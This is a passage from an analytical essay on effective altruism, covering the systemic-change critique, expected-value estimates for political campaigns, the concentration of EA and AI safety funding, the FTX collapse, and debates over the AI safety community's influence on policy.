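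Lechterman also checked how GiveWell treated the problem. In 2016 GiveWell wrote that it had little sense of how much it mattered that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation might displace government spending. It has since added allowances for displaced funding to its estimates, but these cover only money, and Clough's argument is about political pressure, which is much harder to quantify. *Effective altruism's blind spot*, another EA Forum post, proposes that evaluators track people who do not receive a programme and lower their estimates when harm is plausible but hard to measure.

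Charities can strengthen governments too. The development blog Roving Bandit (2015) quoted the researcher Jessica Brass, who found that government agencies notice what charities do well and copy it. The blog added that it could match every anecdote about aid weakening the tie between citizens and their state with one pointing the other way. Much of this debate relies on such conflicting anecdotes, which leave the average effect unknown.

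Angus Deaton, another economist in the forum, denied that children are dying for lack of a few thousand dollars. He argued that development is a political problem and that aid often makes the politics worse. His main example was Rwanda. He accused its president, Paul Kagame, of providing health care for mothers and children in exchange for foreign support for an oppressive government. Deaton said he tells students who want to help to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade, tariffs that hurt African farmers, and trade deals that benefit only drug companies.

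Deaton's evidence mostly concerns large flows of aid, much of it from governments. Bed nets are harder than money for a dictator to divert to the army. Singer replied that Deaton, in his own book, had called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV and smallpox strong. The claim about the few thousand dollars also confuses why a child died with whether a donation could have prevented the death. A child may die because the health system is failing, but might still have lived if someone had paid for a net.

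### Symptoms and causes

Lechterman describes malaria and intestinal worms as failures of public policy. In 2018 the World Health Organization certified Paraguay as free of malaria and credited the government's policies. In Japan's Yamanashi prefecture, local governments eliminated schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, after a four-hundred-year struggle. A donor who pays for pills every year treats the symptoms but does not change the public health system.

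Lechterman then argues from the effective altruists' own reasoning. They accept gambles when the expected value, meaning the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, is high enough. They also count future people as much as present ones. China's agricultural reforms helped lift 800 million people out of poverty, and good institutions tend to sustain themselves, so their benefits reach many generations. Lechterman concludes that reform should be the movement's main strategy even if the data are weak and success is unlikely.

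But the governments of Paraguay, Japan and China wanted these changes. The cases show that institutions matter a great deal, which few people in this argument deny, but not whether a foreign donor could have caused or sped up the changes. A donor needs to know that before deciding where to give.

### What evaluators can measure

*Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, by the political philosopher Iason Gabriel (2017), gave the fullest early account of why evaluators might overlook reform. Gabriel distinguished thin and thick versions of effective altruism. The thin version holds only that people should do the most good they can and use evidence to find it. The thick version, which he criticized, also measures good by welfare and favors quantified comparisons and trials.

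Researchers can choose at random which villages get bed nets, but they cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries. Trials therefore suit small projects with quick results. Gabriel noted that all but one of the top charities then recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, which many trials had studied. He worried that the preference for trials had led effective altruists to overlook campaigning.

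Gabriel also asked what the measurements leave out. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that lifts literate men in cities out of poverty or one that helps illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, and the first produces more total welfare. He thinks effective altruists would choose the first, and that if they make such choices often enough, they will neglect the worst-off people. He suggested using equality to break ties and checking whether recommended programmes violate anyone's rights. In *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence*, researchers including staff of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that the critique was weaker than he suggested but useful. Gabriel thought many of the problems fixable and the movement worth supporting.

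In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) argues that effective altruism's neglect of institutions cannot be fixed. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on effective altruist principles. Nine organisations received one of its two highest ratings for 2019, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Of those eight, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two put more effort into structural change. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare improvements than in its estimates of long-term efforts to change the system.

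Crary says that such ratings leave out groups whose work is hard to quantify, such as vegan organisations in Black neighbourhoods that work through churches and local markets, and activists in poorer countries who oppose the spread of factory farms. Crary (2024) repeats that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective without the means to judge them.

Crary argues that better measurements of social movements would not fix the problem, because effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint. In her view, people can understand a society only with an engaged sense of what matters in it, and they often need to begin from the experience of those it hurts. This is a serious philosophical position, but it gives little help to someone deciding which of two movements should get a fixed sum of money. Crary also grants that better conditions for farmed animals might either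 hasten the end of factory farming or prolong it. To find out which is more likely, someone would have to study effects, including the slow and political ones.

In *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a socialist critic writing for effective altruists makes the more modest complaint that they underrate speculative social analysis and so get wrong answers to their own question. They could accept that criticism without giving up anything they believe in.

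### The reply from principle

Singer replied in the *Boston Review* forum that effective altruists will support reform if it has a higher expected value than bed nets, so finding a strategy that works better does not refute them. He added that people often do not know the root causes of poverty, or know them but cannot change them, and that saving lives in the meantime is "not bad for Band-Aids".

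Brian Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018) developed this into the standard philosophical reply. He argues that effective altruism's principles place no special value on private charity, and already require people to work for institutional change wherever that would do the most good. He also accuses some critics of calling for sweeping change while asking individuals to do very little, such as vote or write to a representative.

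The economist Eva Vivalt's *In defense of effective altruism* accepted much of what the forum's critics said about the movement's choices, but denied that the principles imply those choices. The blogger Ben Kuhn was less comfortable with Singer's answer. He treated it as a common rhetorical trick, which he named in the title of his post, *The Slippery Utilitarian*.

Singer and Berkey are right about the principles, but a principle flexible enough to permit anything is no evidence of how well people apply it. An investor may sincerely promise to buy whatever will earn the most. If he has bought only government bonds for ten years, his clients should ask how he estimates the return on shares.

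In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2025) puts the burden on critics to show that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the $2 billion that GiveWell's donors have given, which he says will save over 200,000 lives. His argument includes a small theory of power, since he thinks the reforms that would help most are often hopeless because their main beneficiaries, such as animals, the global poor and future generations, have little or no political power in a country like the United States.

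Freiman's argument works well against the revolutionaries he has in mind. But Lechterman says that few if any critics want to abolish markets or private property, and that most want to improve existing institutions. Deaton's list of tariffs and trade deals fits that description. The demand for comparable evidence also gives an advantage to programmes that produce it, which is what Gabriel and Lechterman were complaining about.

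Richard Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* comes closer to the real disagreement, which is about how likely revolution is to do great good or great harm. Pettigrew is a philosopher who gives to GiveWell's charities and opposes longtermism, and the book is a collection of critical essays that Crary co-edited. He notes that longtermists fund small increases in the already tiny chance of a very long and happy future. Revolutionaries also ask people to back a small chance of an enormous gain, and both might make things much worse. So an effective altruist who funds longtermist projects cannot dismiss revolution merely because it is unlikely to succeed. Pettigrew thinks reformers and revolutionaries can disagree about the probabilities and both be reasonable, given what is known now. He suggests looking for more evidence, for instance in the communes where some radicals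 have tried their ideas on a small scale.

### Estimating the value of a campaign

A hypothetical $2 million campaign has some chance of winning a reform that would save 100,000 lives. The expected number of lives saved is that chance multiplied by 100,000.

| Chance that the campaign brings about the reform | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | 400 | $5,000 |
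| 0.1% | 100 | $20,000 |

Freiman uses $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation. At that cost, the campaign is as good a choice as bed nets if its chance of success is 0.4%, a much better one at 1%, and a much worse one at 0.1%. His figures for GiveWell's donors as a whole imply a cost of a little under $10,000 a life, which would lower the break-even chance to about 0.2%.

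The method therefore handles politics easily once someone supplies the probability. But we can learn very little from experience about probabilities this small. Even though no two campaigns are really alike, suppose a researcher finds 100 that are similar enough to compare, and all of them failed. If the true chance of success was 1%, the probability of 100 failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it was 0.1%, the probability is about 90%. The failures would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, although the two figures differ by a factor of ten.

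The chance in the table must also be the chance that the campaign causes the reform to pass. If the reform would have passed anyway, the $2 million saved no lives. If it would have passed five years later without the campaign, only the lives saved during those five years count as the campaign's effect.

Reforms can also backfire. Alexander warned in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015) that people who want to change whole systems may be confident and wrong, and can do far more damage than a wasted donation would. If the invented campaign has a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives and a 0.5% chance of causing as many deaths, the expected gain falls from 1,000 lives to 500, and the cost per life saved doubles to $4,000. This risk is a good reason to study a reform carefully before backing it, but a weaker reason to avoid politics, since bad laws also stay in force when careful people keep out.

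Singer has tried this kind of estimate on a campaign by Oxfam, an international charity, to get Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. He compared the cost of the campaign with the increase in the farm budget and found a return of 580% in one year. Lechterman doubts that the number means much. A government can reverse a budget the next year, and Oxfam won partly because it had spent decades building a reputation, expertise and local partnerships. Donors who insisted on a measured return from every campaign would never have paid for that. Lechterman also thinks a well-publicised failure in Ghana might have been worth the money if it had strengthened the idea that a country's oil belongs to its people.

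Lechterman draws on the political scientist Steven Teles, who compared American political funders from the 1970s to the 2000s. According to Teles, liberal foundations concentrated on measurable results, while conservative ones supported organisations for the long run and let them adapt. Teles credits the conservative approach with part of the movement's success. Other factors also helped conservatives, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that political donors may do better to judge an organisation's strength than the return on each campaign.

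### Acting together

Some critics accept the arithmetic about single donations but still think it gives the wrong answer. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, whom Freiman quotes, says that effective altruists dismiss political activism because one person's contribution is negligible, and that this way of calculating guarantees the system will survive.

Freiman answers with a version of Singer's drowning child. Hundreds of children are drowning in a large lake, and the town is building a fence round it. A volunteer can help build the fence, though it will have too many or too few builders whatever she does, or she can be a lifeguard and save several children. She should obviously be a lifeguard. To the objection that the fence would never go up if everyone reasoned like this, Freiman replies that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, and that this is no reason not to become one.

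The example reaches its conclusion by assuming that one more builder cannot make a difference. If the fence would instead save 10,000 children, and there is one chance in a thousand that this volunteer decides whether the town finishes it, her expected contribution is ten lives, which is probably more than she would save as a lifeguard. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year is also in a different position from one volunteer, since it could hire the whole crew.

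The philosopher Alexander Dietz offered a neater case. Two donors, A and B, can each either lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly or give to a campaign to relax immigration limits. The campaign will lift millions out of poverty if both donors support it, and will fail otherwise. The table shows how many people escape poverty, with "millions" taken as two million.

| | B gives to GiveDirectly | B gives to the campaign |
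|---|---|---|
| **A gives to GiveDirectly** | 2 | 1 |
| **A gives to the campaign** | 1 | 2,000,000 |

If both give to GiveDirectly, neither can do better by switching alone, but they miss an enormous gain that they could achieve by switching together. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete because it overlooks what its members ought to do as a group. Unlike the AI companies in the earlier example of a race, these donors want the same thing, and each needs only to be confident that the other will switch too.

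With these numbers, though, each donor needs hardly any confidence that the other will join. If A thinks B will back the campaign with probability *q*, then by backing it too, A lifts an expected 2,000,000 × *q* people out of poverty and gives up helping the one person GiveDirectly would have helped. The campaign is the better choice if *q* is more than one in two million. Freiman says that each donor would lean towards GiveDirectly without some assurance about the other, but a donor who maximises expected value would do so only if she was almost certain that the other wouldn't back the campaign. The problem becomes serious when the campaign would help far fewer people. If it would lift only three people out of poverty, A needs to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will join.

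Berkey (2019) replied in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that Dietz had not given a plausible reading of the institutional critique. Freiman instead offers a practical remedy, a contract under which donors pledge $5,000 each and the campaign collects only if pledges reach $10 million, which would take 2,000 donors. If pledges fall short, each donor keeps the $5,000 and receives a $200 bonus. The scheme therefore needs a backer willing to risk owing almost $400,000 in bonuses if it stops one pledge short.

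The contract solves the problem of trust between donors but doesn't deal with opponents, who are missing from both Dietz's table and Freiman's lake example. A meat company or a party that wants tighter borders can respond to an expected $10 million by raising $20 million. Beating such an opponent takes allies, experienced staff and members who turn out more than once, and no single donor's gift looks decisive in building any of these. This is the part of Leiter's complaint that still holds. Effective altruists can meet it within their principles by treating organising people as worth funding, but they have to plan beyond the next grant.

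### The record on funding reform

In his 2015 reply to the critics, *Effective altruists love systemic change*, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed to people in the movement who were already working on policy. Srinivasan had also noticed members taking up factory farming and immigration reform. Coefficient Giving went on to support reform of American criminal justice and housing law, and later AI legislation. In 2021 it turned its criminal justice programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million to start.

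By then the funder had also compared this kind of work with bed nets. Alexander Berger, one of its leaders, argued in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019) that its American policy programmes might do less good per dollar than GiveWell's recommendations. Critics can fairly reply that the estimates for policy were much less certain than those for nets, but the people with the most money did consider reform. They paid for a good deal of it and became more doubtful about it.

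The farm-animal work also counts against the claim that effective altruists ignore institutions. Crary treats better conditions within industrial farming as the opposite of structural change. But a rule that makes every supplier of a supermarket chain give up cages is lasting and binds powerful companies, and campaigners usually have to force it on them. She does show that the evaluator favored reforms whose effects it could estimate over attempts to replace the industry.

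The critique holds up best against what effective altruists do in practice, especially on global poverty. Lechterman found that in 2018 the case for every one of GiveWell's top charities still rested largely on evidence from trials. An ordinary donor who followed GiveWell's advice would fund bed nets, medicine or cash, and would hear little about the tariffs and drug patents on Deaton's list. That may be the right advice for someone with $500 to give, but it is less obviously right for a movement with billions of dollars, which can pay for research into which reforms are possible and wait twenty years for a result.

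Lechterman thinks the critics underrate a problem that doing more of this would create. Since the late 1990s, the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations have pushed American public schools towards competition and performance targets by funding advocacy groups, helping to elect sympathetic officials and attaching conditions to grants for schools short of money. The parents and teachers who disagreed had far fewer resources. If effective altruists acted on the institutional critique and became good at politics, they could drown out their opponents in the same way, and voters cannot remove a donor.

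## Who holds power inside effective altruism, and who can check it?

Two political theorists have based books on the worry that voters cannot remove a donor. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich treats a large foundation as private power over public matters. Its founder doesn't answer to customers either, and can bind the foundation to his wishes long after his death. Taxpayers also share the cost. If a donor gives away $1 million and can deduct it at a rate of 35%, the gift costs her $650,000 and the treasury loses $350,000, which other citizens might have spent differently.

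Emma Saunders-Hastings adds in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can damage relations between equals even when it works. The donor may settle a question that citizens should settle together, or attach conditions because he assumes that recipients cannot judge what is good for them. Suppose the factory owner offers to pay for the town's only school if he can choose what it teaches. The children may learn more than they would in a school the council could afford, but their parents lose their say in what is taught.

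Neither author wants to abolish philanthropy, and Reich gives one of the best arguments for it. Politicians face elections every few years and companies need something to sell, but a foundation can back an odd idea for twenty years and survive its failure. If the idea works, the public can decide whether to adopt it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a fitting example, a $250,000 grant the funder made in 2019 to students who wanted to run a summer programme in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now trains several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

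The other common defence is pluralism. A donor has limited power over an applicant who can take the same proposal to someone else. How well this works for effective altruists depends on how many other donors they have.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $200 million of it, so roughly four fifths came from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

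GiveWell, the other apparent large source of funding, increasingly passes on the same couple's money. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). In July 2026 Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge, made mainly because Coefficient expects much more money to arrive later.

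AI safety has more funders on paper. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the EA Forum, gives rough estimates for the largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
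| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient gave nearly three quarters of the AI safety money from all the funders on the list, including the smaller ones, in 2025 and should give about 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and should have about 2.7 in 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated, although the largest funder will have more than doubled its spending.

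Much more money may come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and that sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. A few days after the listing, those shares were worth about $74 billion, more than seventy times what Coefficient directed in 2025. About half the staff have joined a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of shares, in some cases three to one. By one estimate they have pledged $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's prospectus says the promises are revocable and not legally binding.

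All these sums depend on the share price, and nobody knows how much will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Reich's objection applies especially to the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns it outright and by late November had not explained how it would govern the fund.

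### What dependence does to grantees

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he reports sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. One programme officer's judgement can decide whether a grantee survives, and often no other funder could take over. Lewars admits that he would gain from a more divided market, since he runs an advisory firm and a small fund. But Coefficient itself has also called its share of AI safety funding concentrated and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source.

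The funder also helps decide which organisations exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Staff sometimes identify a gap in the field, find a founder to fill it and help them set up. Founders who start this way may be excellent, but they owe their position to the people who chose them, so they hold what Samo Burja calls borrowed power.

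A grantee can become cautious even if no one threatens her. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that criticising the main funder's strategy will end her career in the field. If the criticism is right, the whole field benefits, but she alone bears the risk. She may keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism, and the funder won't know that it missed anything.

More funders would help her. If each would turn down an awkward but valuable project with probability 0.8, one funder gives it a 20% chance. With fifteen funders deciding independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

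1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If each of fifteen funders independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To reduce the danger, Lewars suggests a small number of professional funders who share their assessments. That would help, but it would also make their decisions less independent, and the awkward researcher needs that independence.

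Donors can also share the same interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though according to Pollard, a spokesperson has said that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. Grantmakers may instead have refused because they thought the group ineffective, and outsiders cannot tell which reason is the true one. If ten new foundations were funded with Anthropic shares, there would be more funders, but outsiders would have the same doubt about their decisions.

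Some grantees protect themselves by refusing certain funding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, does accept money from the companies. Transformer discloses in the article that its own main funder is Coefficient, so Coefficient also helps fund the reporting on this dependence.

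### "Democratising Risk"

The most prominent internal challenge to this arrangement came from two researchers whose institutes relied on the donors concerned. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Coefficient, and Luke Kemp at a Cambridge centre that the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which they thought also appealed to important funders.

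Cremer and Kemp traced the approach to three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable to develop beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, on which the far future often matters most when people choose what to do now. Bostrom built on such ideas to define existential risk. Under his definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years, but never reached technological maturity, would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They thought it was risky for a whole field to rely on this view, though they did not say that its unpopularity made it false.

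They also feared what governments might do with the research. Leaders have often used emergencies to escape legal limits, and extinction is the largest emergency anyone can invoke. In the United States, the threat of nuclear war led to far more official secrecy and to the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom, a respected philosopher, had written that some future technologies might require constant worldwide surveillance, and they thought an aspiring autocrat could use his paper to justify it.

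Cremer and Kemp's remedy was to let more people decide. Citizens' assemblies would discuss which futures people want, and proposals to reduce risk would need the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the consequences. They argued that this is fairer and that voters would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future. They also cited theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group solves problems better than a less varied group whose members are more accurate.

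The last argument is weaker than it looks. In Hong and Page's model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, whereas Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about which futures are good. Their nuclear example also comes from a democracy, whose voters did not prevent the change. And no assembly can include people not yet born. These objections do not defeat the argument from consent, because people can have a right to refuse a risk even if they are no better than experts at estimating it.

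When the paper came out, Cremer published an account of how she and Kemp had written it. It had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some readers engaged generously. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders and losing grants. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Her account is therefore evidence about the people who depended on the funders more than about the funders, who may never have intended to punish anyone.

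MacAskill replied that he was sorry for what they had gone through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The following year the movement held a contest for critical essays with $100,000 in prizes. Both were real responses, but they left the movement's leaders and their chosen judges to decide which critics to pay.

Cremer also called for the movement to break up large funding bodies, publish how it makes funding decisions, protect whistleblowers and give members some control over grants. She later said she had never wanted to put every decision to a vote. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a 2023 forum post, states an objection in its title. Donors who lost control over grants could give their money elsewhere.

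It is also unclear who would vote. If readers of the EA Forum chose the grants, Coefficient would answer to a few thousand self-selected people, many of whom hope for grants. The families who receive bed nets would still have no vote. Member control would therefore do little to meet the objection in Reich's and Saunders-Hastings's books, which concerns the public. Protecting whistleblowers and publishing reasons for decisions avoid this problem because neither requires deciding who gets a vote.

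### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously posted a long essay, *Doing EA Better*. They argued that the movement rewards shallow criticism, such as a correction to a cost estimate, but resists criticism of its basic assumptions or leading figures. People who tried the second kind, they wrote, had to pose as deferential beginners and disguise their objections as questions, or others would say they reasoned badly or did not share the movement's values. The group wanted more outside expertise and less concentrated control over money.

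A well-known researcher at a central effective altruist organisation replied that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked for cases other than Cremer and Kemp's in which critics had suffered. The essayists answered that someone so well placed was a poor judge of the movement's openness, and that there are few examples because frightened people don't publish. The researcher also defended the preference for colleagues with shared values, arguing that two people who disagree about whether stopping AI progress would be good will struggle to run a project on it together.

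Their answer may be true, but it makes the charge very hard to disprove, since a movement with no frightened critics would also have few examples. A confidential survey of grantees would be better evidence, especially if it asked what they had decided not to write. The authors' anonymity is slight evidence that they feared something, but it also kept readers from checking whether they had interests of their own. As for shared values, people who run a project together need to agree on its aim, but this is a poor reason to choose a funder's auditors or board members from the same circle.

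### FTX

By then the movement had lost its second-largest donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had once worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. His Future Fund committed about $160 million in 2022, including millions to the Centre and other organisations linked to MacAskill, who advised the fund. Bankman-Fried also spent heavily on American elections. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year sentence.

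Several leading effective altruists had heard complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried long before FTX collapsed. In 2018 a group of senior staff left Alameda, his trading firm, after a dispute over how he ran it. Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* in March 2023 that people who knew him then had warned leaders of the movement, including William MacAskill, that he was dishonest, careless with risk and unwilling to adopt ordinary business controls. These warnings came before the fraud and did not allege it.

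The movement's defenders point out that professional investors also missed the fraud at FTX. The venture capital firm Sequoia and Singapore's state investment company Temasek each wrote off more than $200 million, and Temasek had spent about eight months examining the company. The defenders argue that a few philosophers and grantmakers could hardly have found what these investors missed.

That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists should have detected the fraud, but it explains less about what they did with the information they had. The investors studied documents that Bankman-Fried's company gave them, while the movement's leaders had testimony from former colleagues who had watched him work. The two groups also faced different risks. A venture capital firm expects some of its companies to fail, so it spreads its money among many. Effective altruists had made Bankman-Fried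 a public example of earning money to give it away, and some grantees had hired staff relying on his promises.

Checks were weak both at FTX and among the charities it funded. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier handled the collapse of Enron, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and MacAskill advised it while both sat on boards at Effective Ventures, which received grants from the fund. People with doubts about the donor had no independent body to turn to, and those who would hear their complaints had good reason to hope they were false.

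Critics disagree about the underlying cause. The philosopher Leif Wenar criticized effective altruism's philosophy itself in *Wired* after the sentencing. According to Schliesser (2024), *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Wenar argued that aid has harmful side effects and uncertain benefits, and that it predictably rewards aid workers while distorting power among the people it is meant to help. Pettigrew replied that neither the side effects nor the uncertainty is enough reason to stop giving. Schliesser thought this reply missed Wenar's point about power, but found Wenar's alternative too dependent on heroic individuals.

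In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer blamed the way the movement was organised. She granted that getting the movement's ideas past institutional barriers may be effective, but observed that such barriers usually exist to restrain favours and biases, so bypassing them eventually harms rigour and fairness. Blunt made a related argument about MacAskill's defence that his book had told readers not to do harm in pursuit of good ends. Blunt replied that a doctor's oath means little without a professional body that can enforce it.

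The structural diagnosis fits the FTX case better than Wenar's does. Bankman-Fried may well have used effective altruist reasoning to excuse himself, but many people commit fraud without it, and most people who accept it have stolen nothing. The warnings did reach the leaders, but no procedure obliged them to act. Some of Cremer's proposals would have helped more than others. A vote among members would probably have favoured Bankman-Fried, who was popular. An independent investigator might have taken the warnings more seriously, and a limit on how much any charity could take from one donor would have reduced the damage even if everyone had trusted Bankman-Fried.

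### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures published only a short summary. The inquiry did not establish why leaders across the movement had discounted the warnings, and no independent investigator has published an answer. Effective Ventures also agreed to return to the bankrupt FTX everything it had received from the company in 2022, about $27 million.

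MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards of Effective Ventures, which began turning its projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, into separate organisations. A scandal or lawsuit at one project therefore no longer threatens all the others. A small working group studied broader reforms and published advice on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but could not require anyone to follow it.

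Most of Cremer's larger proposals were never adopted. No major funder gave members or recipients a binding vote, and the nearest equivalent is an occasional election in which EA Forum users divide a comparatively tiny sum among charities. The largest funder was not broken up and has grown, although it now seeks out other donors and in 2025 more than doubled the money it directed from them.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but many still have little choice. Coefficient Giving said it was speeding up its grants in 2026 partly because Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster and Coefficient Giving now deferred more to that preference. A grantee or a family in Burkina Faso who would rather the money lasted longer has no comparable way to influence the decision.

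## Has the AI safety community sought power over AI policy, and at what cost?

The donors who support effective altruism have also paid for research and staff that governments use to make AI policy. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. The term describes behaviour, not motives, so it can apply to someone entirely selfless. Ngo also grants that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power.

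His examples are mostly ordinary activities. Members of the community raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control which values AI systems learn. When hiring and awarding grants, they favour people who worry about AI risk. They oppose releasing some research and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They also recruit students, some of them still at high school.

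Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, and he offers three explanations. First, people who judge actions by their results see power as an obvious means to almost any result, while those who care more about rules or character may find it distasteful. Second, many members believe that the rest of the world will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan. Third, the community concentrates on elites who share its motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract, and partly because it started that way.

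Second, Ngo claims that society defends itself against anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their motive. Outsiders can't easily check motives, and people often invent good arguments for what they already wanted, so outsiders look at who would gain power if a proposal succeeded. He expects contests over AI to grow fiercer as more people see that controlling it matters, because some of those who join in will be extremely good at winning power struggles.

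He recommends work that people are more likely to accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing checks that keep power dispersed. He would worry less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since the risks will become harder to miss. He later added that his most important advice might be to stop trying to "ensure" that AI goes well, because anyone with that aim has to control everybody who might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the person trying to control them becomes more worried and seeks more control, which provokes more resistance.

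### Fellows in Congress

The best-known evidence for Ngo's first claim appeared nine months before his post. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay government staff in this way.

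Open Philanthropy had started the scheme itself. Its call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, offered training, help finding a host and a full-time post in Washington. A separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the programme independently from the beginning, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Host offices and fellows decide what the fellows work on.

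The press reports show where the fellows worked, but not what they changed. Offices choose whether to host a fellow, and those already worried about AI are more likely to want one, so comparing offices with and without fellows can overstate the fellows' effect. Suppose 7 of the 10 offices with a fellow (70%) support an AI bill, compared with 27 of the 90 without one (30%). If the ten offices would have supported the bill with probability 0.65 anyway, the fellows' power over that decision, on Dahl's measure, was only 0.05, rather than the 0.40 gap between the two groups. None of the reports compares what the offices did with what they would have done without a fellow.

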